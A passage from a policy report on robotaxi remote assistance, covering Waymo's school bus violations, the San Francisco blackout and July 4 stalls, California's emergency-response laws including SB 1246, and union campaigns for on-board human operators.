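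The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The five later passes were weaker evidence against the repair than the district suggested, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17 and some of those cars may still have had the old software. But this was also a good reason to stop driving past schools until every car had the new version.

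Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped service at those times and whether it planned a recall. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) did not order Waymo to do either. Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the filing did not change how they drove.

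The district also offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test in early December. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the district's police had issued 25 tickets and that Waymo had paid each one on time. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026) reports that another Waymo passed a bus on March 25 and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA's recall query into the incidents after the repair covers 2,895 vehicles.

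The immediate cause of one of those incidents, on January 12, is already known to be a remote assistant's wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was traveling east on East Oltorf Street, a four-lane road with no median. A school bus had stopped on the other side to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

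Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US license and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The assistant's location matters to both questions, and neither a missing license nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. Waymo's assistants without US licenses are in the Philippines, and its US centers have the shorter delay. The stop arms were also still out when the car drove past, so even a slightly old picture should have shown them. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered as they did. In January, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

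### Can the ADS reject bad advice?

Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its automated driving system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths.

The ADS can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it sent because it couldn't determine the answer itself. In Austin, the ADS couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were active, and the human's "No" removed the reason for waiting. Its sensors may have shown a clear road ahead, but the bus could still have hidden a child, which is why the law makes drivers wait even when they see nobody.

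The incident shows that a wrong answer from remote staff can lead to an illegal and dangerous maneuver, and that the final check on board cannot be relied on to stop it. It doesn't disprove Waymo's narrower claim about unsafe paths, and it isn't a direct test of Zoox's system. A stricter design might have kept the car waiting until a second person agreed, which would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds.

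Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended its cars in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, saying that they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they outperform human drivers. Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street, which gives him some support. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. But human drivers meet far more school buses in Austin than Waymos do, so the totals are not enough to tell which are safer.

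Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". His comparison seems fair even though the 25 tickets were spread across a fleet, because the cars run the same software and a single company receives all the tickets. The citations reportedly ended after March, which suggests that Waymo eventually corrected the problem, though it took most of a school year.

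### Whether remote help counts as oversight

Companies often mention remote staff to reassure people that humans are still involved. Even when he asked NHTSA to investigate the use of such staff, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. It is less clear that they oversee the ADS, since in normal operation the ADS determines when they become involved.

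There is a good argument for letting the vehicle decide when to ask for help. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. An assistant who gets a specific question and answers it in seconds may pay better attention than one who watches uneventful video for hours. Waymo's assistants can also log out when they are tired, and the system sends their work to someone else.

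Remote assistance is limited because an ADS does not request help with an error it has not detected. The 2025 software fault seems to have been of this kind, since Waymo's recall report mentions no request for advice. In the Cruise crash, too, the car began to pull over by itself. Remote assistance can help with difficulties the ADS detects, but someone has to be watching, in the vehicle or remotely, to catch the ones it misses.

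Even when the ADS does send a request, the human starts at a disadvantage. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators of autonomous vehicles*, Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) argued that remote workers lack much of what a driver senses and have to work out what is happening from a distance. This takes time. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgment of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

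An assistant who only has to say whether a bus's lights are flashing doesn't need to know the position of every car, so a few seconds may be enough. But a narrow question makes it easy to overlook the rest of the scene, such as children waiting at the curb. The companies also reward speed. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how long they take to resolve a request. There is no evidence that haste caused the mistake in Novi, but a regulator investigating it should ask how long the assistant took.

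The remote staff who answer vehicles' requests work for the fleet company or its contractors, so they cannot provide the outside check that oversight requires. Waymo logs every interaction, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts. An outside inspector could provide that check by reviewing a sample of these records and counting the wrong answers.

Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance program in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centers and confirmed that its policies and practices followed industry recommendations. In its account of the audit, Waymo doesn't say how often assistants gave wrong answers. The public knows about the wrong answer in Austin because the school bus had cameras and the NTSB investigated.

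## Staffing and emergency response rules

A wrong answer from a remote assistant may lead one car to do something dangerous, but cars can stop all over a city when assistants cannot keep up with requests for help. This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and the traffic signals went dark.

### The San Francisco power cut

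Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer before moving. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it was revising them to suit its present scale.

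In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) wrote that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours after noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Nine minutes before that, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five such messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*. City staff were also phoning Waymo's hotline for first responders. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March that her staff made 31 calls and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

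Waymo had 829 cars in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of those ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were ordinary waits in heavy traffic. Several accounts say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times.

A few of the stops caused most of the known harm. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

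Waymo was slow to give a full account. In January its representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the same hearing, the company claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but it disclosed the number three weeks later. It also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. By March it was apologizing to the city's supervisors. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, called the delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable". He said Waymo had not paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

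That was considerate to passengers, but Waymo could have let them finish their trips while refusing new ones. Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the problem an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

### How a queue forms

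Such a queue can form quickly. If 1,500 cars request help at the same moment and each request takes two minutes, there are 3,000 minutes of work to do. Seventy assistants sharing it evenly would need about 43 minutes, and 400 would need seven and a half.

These numbers are illustrative. Far fewer than 1,500 cars were in the blackout, their requests came over several hours, and the two-minute figure is a guess. Waymo had roughly 70 assistants on duty in early 2026, but they served all of its cities, so not all of them would have been available for San Francisco.

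The estimated delay depends heavily on the guess about handling time. At ten seconds per request, 70 people would answer all 1,500 in under four minutes. Waymo says its assistants usually answer within seconds, so a single wave of questions should not have caused a long delay. But the cars kept meeting new dark signals, more than eight each on average, and could ask again at each one. An assistant probably also needs longer to judge a dark, crowded intersection than to answer a routine question. Waymo has not published how long the answers took that evening, so it is hard to say how many more assistants it needed.

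Average demand is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs on duty. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 requests help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants are busy. If the requests are unrelated, that number typically varies by about five either way (the square root of the average), so a company with 70 assistants on duty would seem to have plenty to spare. But a blackout can cause hundreds of cars to request help at the same time. If 800 of the cars each request help every two minutes, those cars alone need 200 assistants.

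Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others during the blackout, so someone had to free them in the right order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time would have trouble noticing which cars are blocking others.

A company can handle surges in its cars' requests for help by having more staff available or by reducing the number of requests. Waymo's technical changes after the blackout were aimed at reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert. Reducing requests is much cheaper than paying hundreds of people to wait for an emergency, and it's probably better for traffic because fewer cars have to stop and wait for an answer. But these changes prepare the fleet for another blackout,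 and the next surge may have a different cause.

### July 4 and the federal letter

On July 4, 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections as more than 100,000 people tried to go home from the fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, delaying some for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur. Dozens of the cars stalled and several ran out of battery, The Next Web reported in *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). More than 30 of Waymo's cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

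Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" in a statement in Fox News' *Waymo drives through exploding firework in San Francisco*. The company also said it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup games. Congestion was part of the problem, and human drivers also got stuck, but a human driver with a low battery can decide to leave early or pull into a side street.

Extra remote assistants would have done little for a car with a dead battery, which needs a tow truck. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described another problem to KQED: the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and "the rest turn into paperweights" if the one in front can't handle a situation.

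Lurie, who had championed robotaxis as good for the city's economy, wrote to the state transportation secretary later that month to ask that companies prove they could handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deployed. He asked the state because the city cannot impose such a test itself.

On July 8, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a pattern that had emerged over several months. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that performs inadequately even when nothing has broken. He also said developers could not excuse them by calling emergency scenes rare "edge cases".

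Morrison told companies to concentrate on the problem but did not order any particular fix. He said NHTSA would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, and reminded them of the agency's enforcement powers. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published the outcome of those meetings.

The improvements Waymo has described in public mostly predate the letter. In March it told San Francisco's supervisors that it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize the most urgent problems. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It had also trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars, which is useful but still leaves the work to them. The recall it filed in November covered how its cars respond to manual traffic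 control as well as closed freeway lanes, so the problem Morrison described still needed fixing four months later.

In August, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and make NHTSA set minimum standards for how automated vehicles support emergency crews. The current Congress is unlikely to act on it, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). For now, the detailed rules come from California.

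### California's rules since July 2026

In 2024, California passed a law on communication with emergency crews. It took effect on July 1, 2026, three days before the fireworks, and applies to vehicles with no human operator on board. The law places the duties on the "manufacturer", which in practice is the company that holds the DMV permit.

The company must run a free emergency phone line whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Someone who knows what all those vehicles are doing must answer within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilize a vehicle, let an officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds.

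An emergency official can also send the company an "emergency geofencing message", which specifies an area by street address, intersection or coordinates and how long vehicles should stay away. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to sending the instruction, so a car that is boxed in or waiting for an assistant may take much longer to get out.

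These rules would have dealt with the 53-minute hold. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, described the difference between that wait and 30 seconds as "massive". But an employee who answers promptly still has to get the car moved, and the 2024 law does not require the company to send anyone. Damon Conklin, a lobbyist for the League of California Cities, pointed out this gap in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). If no company employee is on the scene, the emergency crew may have to move the car.

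The power to close an area would probably not have prevented the July 4 jam either. The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which hardly describes a scheduled fireworks show. A company also has 30 business days to set up the message channel after an official asks for it, so a city that asked on July 1 might have had to wait until mid-August.

Trucks over about 10,000 pounds need the phone line and must obey the closures, but they don't need the voice link. The DMV can write separate rules for them.

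The 2024 law's main sanction for robotaxis is that the DMV cannot renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies. This certification alone is enough, although complaints of long holds would give the DMV good reason to doubt it.

### How SB 1246 lost its ratio

As first drafted, Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 would have gone further by setting a minimum number of remote workers and a deadline for getting a technician to the scene. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill, which in California means that the union promoted it and helped argue for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the April version, the Senate Appropriations Committee recorded the changes made in May, and the chaptered text is the law as signed on September 30, 2026.

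| Subject | Bill in April | Bill after May changes | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers per robotaxi | At least 1 to 3 | At least 1 to 5 | No ratio |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90 percent of the time | Immediate dispatch, with arrival times left to DMV guidelines |
| Who must be in the United States | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | The same | Remote drivers |
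| Who needs a license under the bill | All three, from California | The same | Remote drivers, with a license valid for driving in California |

The ratio would have required Waymo to greatly expand its remote staff. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in and around San Francisco and Los Angeles in September. If all of them were running, the April bill would have required about 700 remote workers on duty for those two areas, and the May version about 420, compared with the roughly 70 Waymo had for the whole country.

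The Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the supervisor-to-vehicle ratio from the bill, although it had supplied the best evidence for one. Its staff cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that a person supervises automated vehicles best when responsible for five to seven and can manage nine for a while. Supervisors with only three tended to intervene unnecessarily because they mistook normal driving for a fault. On that evidence, the original bill's 1-to-3 ratio might have made supervision worse.

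The study is a weak guide for Waymo because its participants watched vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants don't watch a car until it sends a question, so the number they can handle depends on how often the cars send questions. The committee argued that the technology would improve, that a fixed ratio would soon be out of date, and that the state should first see how companies coped with the 30-second rule.

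A ratio would have protected against surges, but at a high staffing cost. In the illustrative fleet of 3,000 cars, a 1-to-5 rule would put 600 assistants on duty. About 200 of them would be busy during the imagined blackout, but only 25 on an ordinary day. The ratio would also have penalized a company for building cars that seldom need help.

The committee was just as doubtful about fixed arrival times. It pointed to unpredictable traffic and the 194,547 crashes that California police recorded in 2023. Opponents had mentioned a stretch of Interstate 40 with 63 miles between exits, where no technician could arrive in 10 minutes. That is a good argument against a single statewide deadline, but it hardly applies to downtown San Francisco, where the company chooses to keep hundreds of cars and could keep technicians nearby.

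The Assembly passed the amended bill by 65 votes to 11, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 28 to 7.

### Why the location rule leaves out assistants

The signed law requires a remote driver to be in the United States and hold the right class of license for the vehicle. It sets no location or license requirement for remote assistants.

The binding section requires only remote drivers to be in the United States, so it does not ban overseas assistants. In its findings, which explain why it acted but are not binding, the legislature declared that people "providing remote input" to vehicles should also be in the country, because distance slows communication.

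The Assembly committee narrowed the rule partly because it saw no need for assistants, who do not drive, to hold a driver's license. It also reasoned that only California residents can get a California license, so requiring one would have excluded Americans living in other states, and the Supreme Court has been skeptical of laws that tie jobs to residency. SEIU still wanted assistants in the United States because robotaxis replace American drivers and it thought the new jobs should stay in the country. That is a reasonable argument about employment, but keeping the jobs in the country doesn't make the work safer.

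Signal delay is mainly a problem in remote driving, so the distinction makes sense. The rule changes almost nothing for now. Tesla's remote drivers already work in Texas and California. Waymo says its staff don't drive its cars remotely, and its assistants in the Philippines can carry on. The rule would matter if a company tried to move remote driving abroad.

### What companies will have to do from 2028

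SB 1246's requirements start on July 1, 2028. In place of the ratio, a company must have enough remote workers to respond immediately to every call or incident where someone requests their support. The law excuses delays caused by a wider telecommunications failure. The company must also have enough communications capacity to handle the most remote sessions it expects to run at once.

The company works out that number from its own hazard analysis and capacity planning. A company that planned only for small power cuts could meet the capacity requirement and still face the same queue as in December 2025. It would be breaking the duty to respond immediately, but the new local penalties do not cover that duty, so the DMV would be responsible for enforcing it.

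The most practical change concerns the local incident technician, whom the company sends to deal with a vehicle in person. The company must dispatch one immediately when a 911 center or emergency official asks, or when it learns that a vehicle is immobilized, is blocking traffic or emergency access, or needs help to get off the road. In this part of the law, "emergency official" includes traffic and parking officers, who are often the first to find a stalled car. The technician must be able to move the vehicle or have it towed, and have authority to make arrangements with the emergency crew on the company's behalf.

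Technicians may work for the company or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. In July, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called that threshold "seemingly arbitrary" because a small towing firm nearby might clear a street sooner than a large contractor half an hour away. The final text also allows contractors to use towing firms that already have agreements with the police or a transportation agency, which addresses much of the objection.

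For vehicles without a steering wheel, such as Zoox's, the April bill would have required an emergency steering wheel. The signed law instead requires that remote staff be able to put such a vehicle in neutral so that people can push it, make it move as an officer directs, or switch it off. If they can't get it moved that way, the company must send a technician or a tow truck. The DMV may not allow commercial use of vehicles that don't meet this requirement.

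When a shared fault disables, or is likely to disable, a "substantial number" of vehicles in one area, the company must immediately tell local authorities the vehicles' location and condition. An earlier draft applied to any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles anywhere, and the communications committee worried that dispatchers would be overwhelmed by notices about minor faults. The new wording leaves room for dispute because the event must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or operations. The blackout probably qualifies, because Waymo's system for answering cars failed. A company could argue that the July 4 incident does not, since it began with a crowd.

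### Penalties and public data

City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue for penalties, which their city or county will keep. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician or give the required notice, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

These penalties would have been modest for the blackout. If Waymo had sent no technician to any of the 63 retrievals, the maximum penalty would have been $315,000. The three vehicles that hindered emergency services could have added $30,000, but only if officials had requested technicians early enough. In the case of the ambulance, which was delayed by 40 minutes, the request would have had to come within the first ten minutes. A court can also consider circumstances beyond the company's control, and Waymo would almost certainly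 have cited the power cut.

The April bill was harsher. It set a $1,000 fine for a drivable car that blocked a lane for more than five minutes, and it made three violations of any kind grounds for suspending a permit or reducing a fleet. Both provisions were later removed. The fine was probably too strict, given how often human drivers double-park for that long. Losing the permit provision matters less than it might seem, because the DMV can already restrict a fleet under its own rules.

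The signed law does not penalize a company if its technician arrives late. The company must dispatch a technician immediately, but the DMV's standards for how soon the technician should arrive will be guidelines. The closest thing to a deadline is the 30-minute limit for blocked emergency work.

The reporting rules may achieve more than the fines. Every quarter, companies must give the DMV records of technicians' response times and of how they handled crashes, obstructions, fleetwide failures and officials' requests. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each company, so the public will be able to see if one company's technicians take twice as long to respond as another's in the same city.

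Earlier versions of the bill required monthly statistics on how often remote staff took control of vehicles, a figure the companies had refused to give Senator Markey. The legislature dropped this requirement, which the transportation committee thought largely duplicated the DMV's new reports on system failures. But those reports don't replace the statistics, because a car can need a human's help many times a day without any part of it failing.

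### The case for and against

SEIU argued that the blackout had shown that neither the companies' operations nor the state's rules were adequate for the number of robotaxis already on the road. Firefighters supported the bill because stopping to move robotaxis keeps crews from doing their own jobs. Carroll complained that her city's responders had become "a default roadside assistance" service. Cortese said in his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor* that crews needed a direct line to someone who could act, "not a corporate voicemail".

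The union also had jobs to protect. Its speakers at the March hearing talked mostly about drivers' livelihoods, and a 1-to-3 ratio would have created many positions. That is a good reason to examine the ratio skeptically, but it has no bearing on the blocked fire trucks, which city officials reported independently. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026) called the bill "landmark legislation" even after the ratio was removed, so the union evidently still valued the rest of the bill. The Teamsters supported it too, though their own bills would put a person in the vehicle.

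The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the companies' trade group, wanted the legislature to wait because the 2024 law and the DMV's revised regulations were only just taking effect. The association also said that no other state had anything like SB 1246, and cited the companies' work in training police and firefighters. Waiting made sense for the phone line, which nobody had yet seen working under the new rules, but less sense for technicians, because the 2024 law did not require companies to send anyone.

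The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organization, argued in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the state should regulate results and leave the methods to the companies. It objected that the proposed ratio took no account of how many requests for help the cars made per hour, trip or mile, and treated remote drivers and assistants alike although their work is very different.

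The foundation was right about the ratio, and its recommendation is fairly close to the final law. But regulating results requires a test, and the law mostly lets each company decide what emergency to prepare for. The DMV could create a test by asking every fleet company to show, in a drill, how long the last car would wait if all its vehicles in a city sent requests for help within the same ten minutes. SB 1246 doesn't require such a drill. In its guidelines on technicians, the DMV must at least consider whether a company can respond to several incidents at once. But the guidelines aren't due until July 2028, and Waymo hopes to have 20,000 vehicles on the road by the end of 2027.

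## The unions' case for a human in every vehicle

SB 1246 will require fleet companies to send a technician to a stranded robotaxi, but the Teamsters want a trained person inside the vehicle before anything goes wrong.

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters represents 1.3 million workers in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, including about 250,000 in California. Its members include drivers of UPS vans, freight trucks, garbage trucks and minibuses for disabled passengers, as well as many workers whose jobs don't involve driving. Most Uber and Lyft drivers have no union contract, so the union's existing members have more to lose from driverless trucks and delivery vans than from robotaxis. Most of the bills the union supports concern trucks.

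### What the Teamsters ask for

The union's main demand is for an on-board operator, a trained human in the vehicle who can take over the driving. California's AB 33, which the union supported in 2025, called this person a "human safety operator". According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 33* (2025), the operator had to know how to run the vehicle and shut it off. Even while the software was driving, the operator needed every qualification the law requires for driving that type of vehicle, so the operator in a big rig would be a licensed trucker.

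The Teamsters also want local governments to have more authority over automated vehicles, and in 2024 they promoted California's SB 915, which would have granted it. Teamsters Local 25 joined a coalition supporting a proposed Boston ordinance, which Waymo described in Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025) as an effective ban on its cars.

Sometimes the union asks regulators to stop a service. On February 2, 2026, ten days after a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica, Teamsters California (2026) called on the CPUC to suspend Waymo's license indefinitely. It cited the collision and Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and accused technology companies of wanting to "replace skilled human labor with AI". In the Los Angeles Times' *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban*, Peter Finn, the group's co-chair, also worried that the cars could be unable to move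 while people were trying to evacuate during an earthquake.

The commission does not appear to have acted on the request, and Waymo kept carrying passengers. An indefinite statewide suspension was hard to justify, given how few injuries Waymo's cars cause on city streets. Finn's concern about an earthquake is more serious, because hundreds of cars had already needed help at the same time during the December blackout.

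### The campaign in the states

In January 2023, California Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, which would have required a driver in the cab of any automated truck on public roads for five years. The bill passed by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that existing law gave the state enough authority to regulate the trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. He vetoed its successor, AB 2286, the next year. In his veto message, included in the California Air Resources Board's *2024* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them.

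AB 33 would have required an on-board operator in any automated vehicle, whatever its weight, that delivered goods to a home or to a business for its own use or retail sale, with fines of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. The bill was more lenient than its predecessors on the heaviest trucks, because a driverless big rig could still have run between warehouses. But it would have outlawed small driverless delivery vehicles that the state already permitted, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 33* (2025) explained. The bill went to the Senate's inactive file on September 9, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025), and appears to have gone no further before the legislative session ended in August 2026.

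| Bill | Vehicles that would need a human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Over 10,000 lb | Passed 69–4 and 36–2, then vetoed |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Over 10,000 lb | Passed, then vetoed |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Those delivering goods to homes and certain businesses | Passed the Assembly 57–7, stalled in the Senate |
| New York S.7758 (2023) | 10,000 lb or more | Not enacted |
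| Massachusetts S.2393/H.3669 | All automated vehicles | Competing with an industry bill in June 2026 |
| Texas HB 4402 (2025) | Automated vehicles | Passed a House committee, not enacted |
| Nevada SB 395 (2025) | Over 26,000 lb | Passed the Senate, failed in the Assembly |
| Maryland HB 1447 | Large commercial vehicles | No reported passage |
| Colorado bill of 2025 | Commercial vehicles | Passed, then vetoed |
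| Colorado HB 26-1286 (2026) | Over 26,000 lb, if voters agreed | No reported passage |

A bill's weight limit determines whose jobs it protects. AB 316 would have covered everything from UPS vans to big rigs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). The higher limit in Nevada and Colorado is roughly the weight at which federal law begins to require a commercial driver's license. After Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's 2025 bill, the union asked lawmakers to let voters decide. Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026) described the proposed referendum as the nation's first statewide ballot question on automated vehicles.

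The Teamsters have been better at stopping the industry's bills than at passing their own. In the first months of 2026, up to May, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, helped block bills favorable to developers in at least eight states. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) named New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland among them. A Teamsters spokesman told Williams (2026), in *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, that the union would try to block any dangerous bill that didn't require an operator and let communities make their own rules.

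In some places, blocking a bill has the same effect as passing a law that requires a human operator. According to *The War on Waymo* (Chiolan, 2026), Massachusetts's permit process already requires a human behind the wheel, so that requirement stays if the industry's bill fails. In Texas and Nevada, driverless vehicles were already legal, so the union needed a new law and did not get one.

California moved into the second group in April 2026, when the DMV opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks. The DMV's original proposal required a company to test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a human operator and another 500,000 without one before charging customers. The state therefore agreed with the Teamsters that these trucks need a human at first, but they disagree about when the human can leave.

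Teamsters California sued on August 5, alleging that the DMV had avoided a legally required study of the rules' economic effects and had failed to consider the danger to other motorists (Teamsters, 2026). The union is asking the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

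A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would also require a licensed monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless car. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban, according to CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*. The council scheduled a tentative vote for October 1, and the ordinance would take effect a year later.

### How SEIU's and Uber's demands differ

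SEIU's bill, SB 1246, allows vehicles to operate with nobody on board and regulates the people who assist them remotely. A fleet company can comply and still save most of what it would have paid drivers, but a rule requiring an operator in every vehicle would remove that saving.

Uber spent years fighting unions, but in 2026 it sided with them in several places. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Uber wants every robotaxi company to run a "hybrid network" that includes human drivers. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that humans drive at least 85 percent of rides during a three-year pilot. Manny Pastreich, president of the New York service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said pressure from Uber and labor had helped delay robotaxis, but that the union was not counting on Uber's support to last.

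Uber's plan would limit the number of robotaxi rides without putting a human in the robotaxi. It would also protect Uber's business, because a hybrid rule would favor a company that already has drivers, and Uber earns no commission in the many cities where Waymo takes bookings through its own app. Waymo says the rule is unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services. Still, Uber reasonably argues that robotaxis usually stay in dense areas and that human drivers can serve everyone else, in a policy paper described in Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026).

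### The safety argument, step by step

The safety case for an on-board operator depends on four premises:

1. Driverless vehicles meet situations they cannot handle.
2. A person on board can handle those situations in time.
3. Remote staff cannot do as well.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

A premise may hold for a truck on a freeway and fail for a robotaxi downtown, or the reverse.

Robotaxis plainly do meet situations they cannot handle. Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes, past school buses and into emergency scenes. Land Line reported that when the DMV barred them from freeways in November, it called their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". But human drivers also meet situations they cannot handle, and they injure people more often per mile than Waymo's cars do on city streets.

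There is much less evidence about trucks. Aurora had around 20 self-driving trucks on the road in October 2026 (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). Large trucks have roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for robotaxis, a truck fleet would need to drive about 176 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, 20 trucks would need 44 years to cover that distance, and 200 would need a little over four.

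California's million test miles are useful for finding common faults, but they are far too few to estimate the rate of fatal crashes. A fleet with ten times the usual rate of fatal crashes would still have about an 84 percent chance of driving a million miles without one.

Supporters of driverless trucks often fill this gap with Waymo's figures, as Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, did in the Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future* (2026). Those figures come from cars in cities and leave out freeways, so they provide very little evidence about an 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph.

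The Teamsters also overstate their case. Robert Mele, a union leader in Houston, complained in a union statement that the trucks cannot drive in most bad weather. That limit is a safety concern mainly when bad weather starts during a trip, since a truck waiting at the depot is not dangerous.

### Taking over at speed

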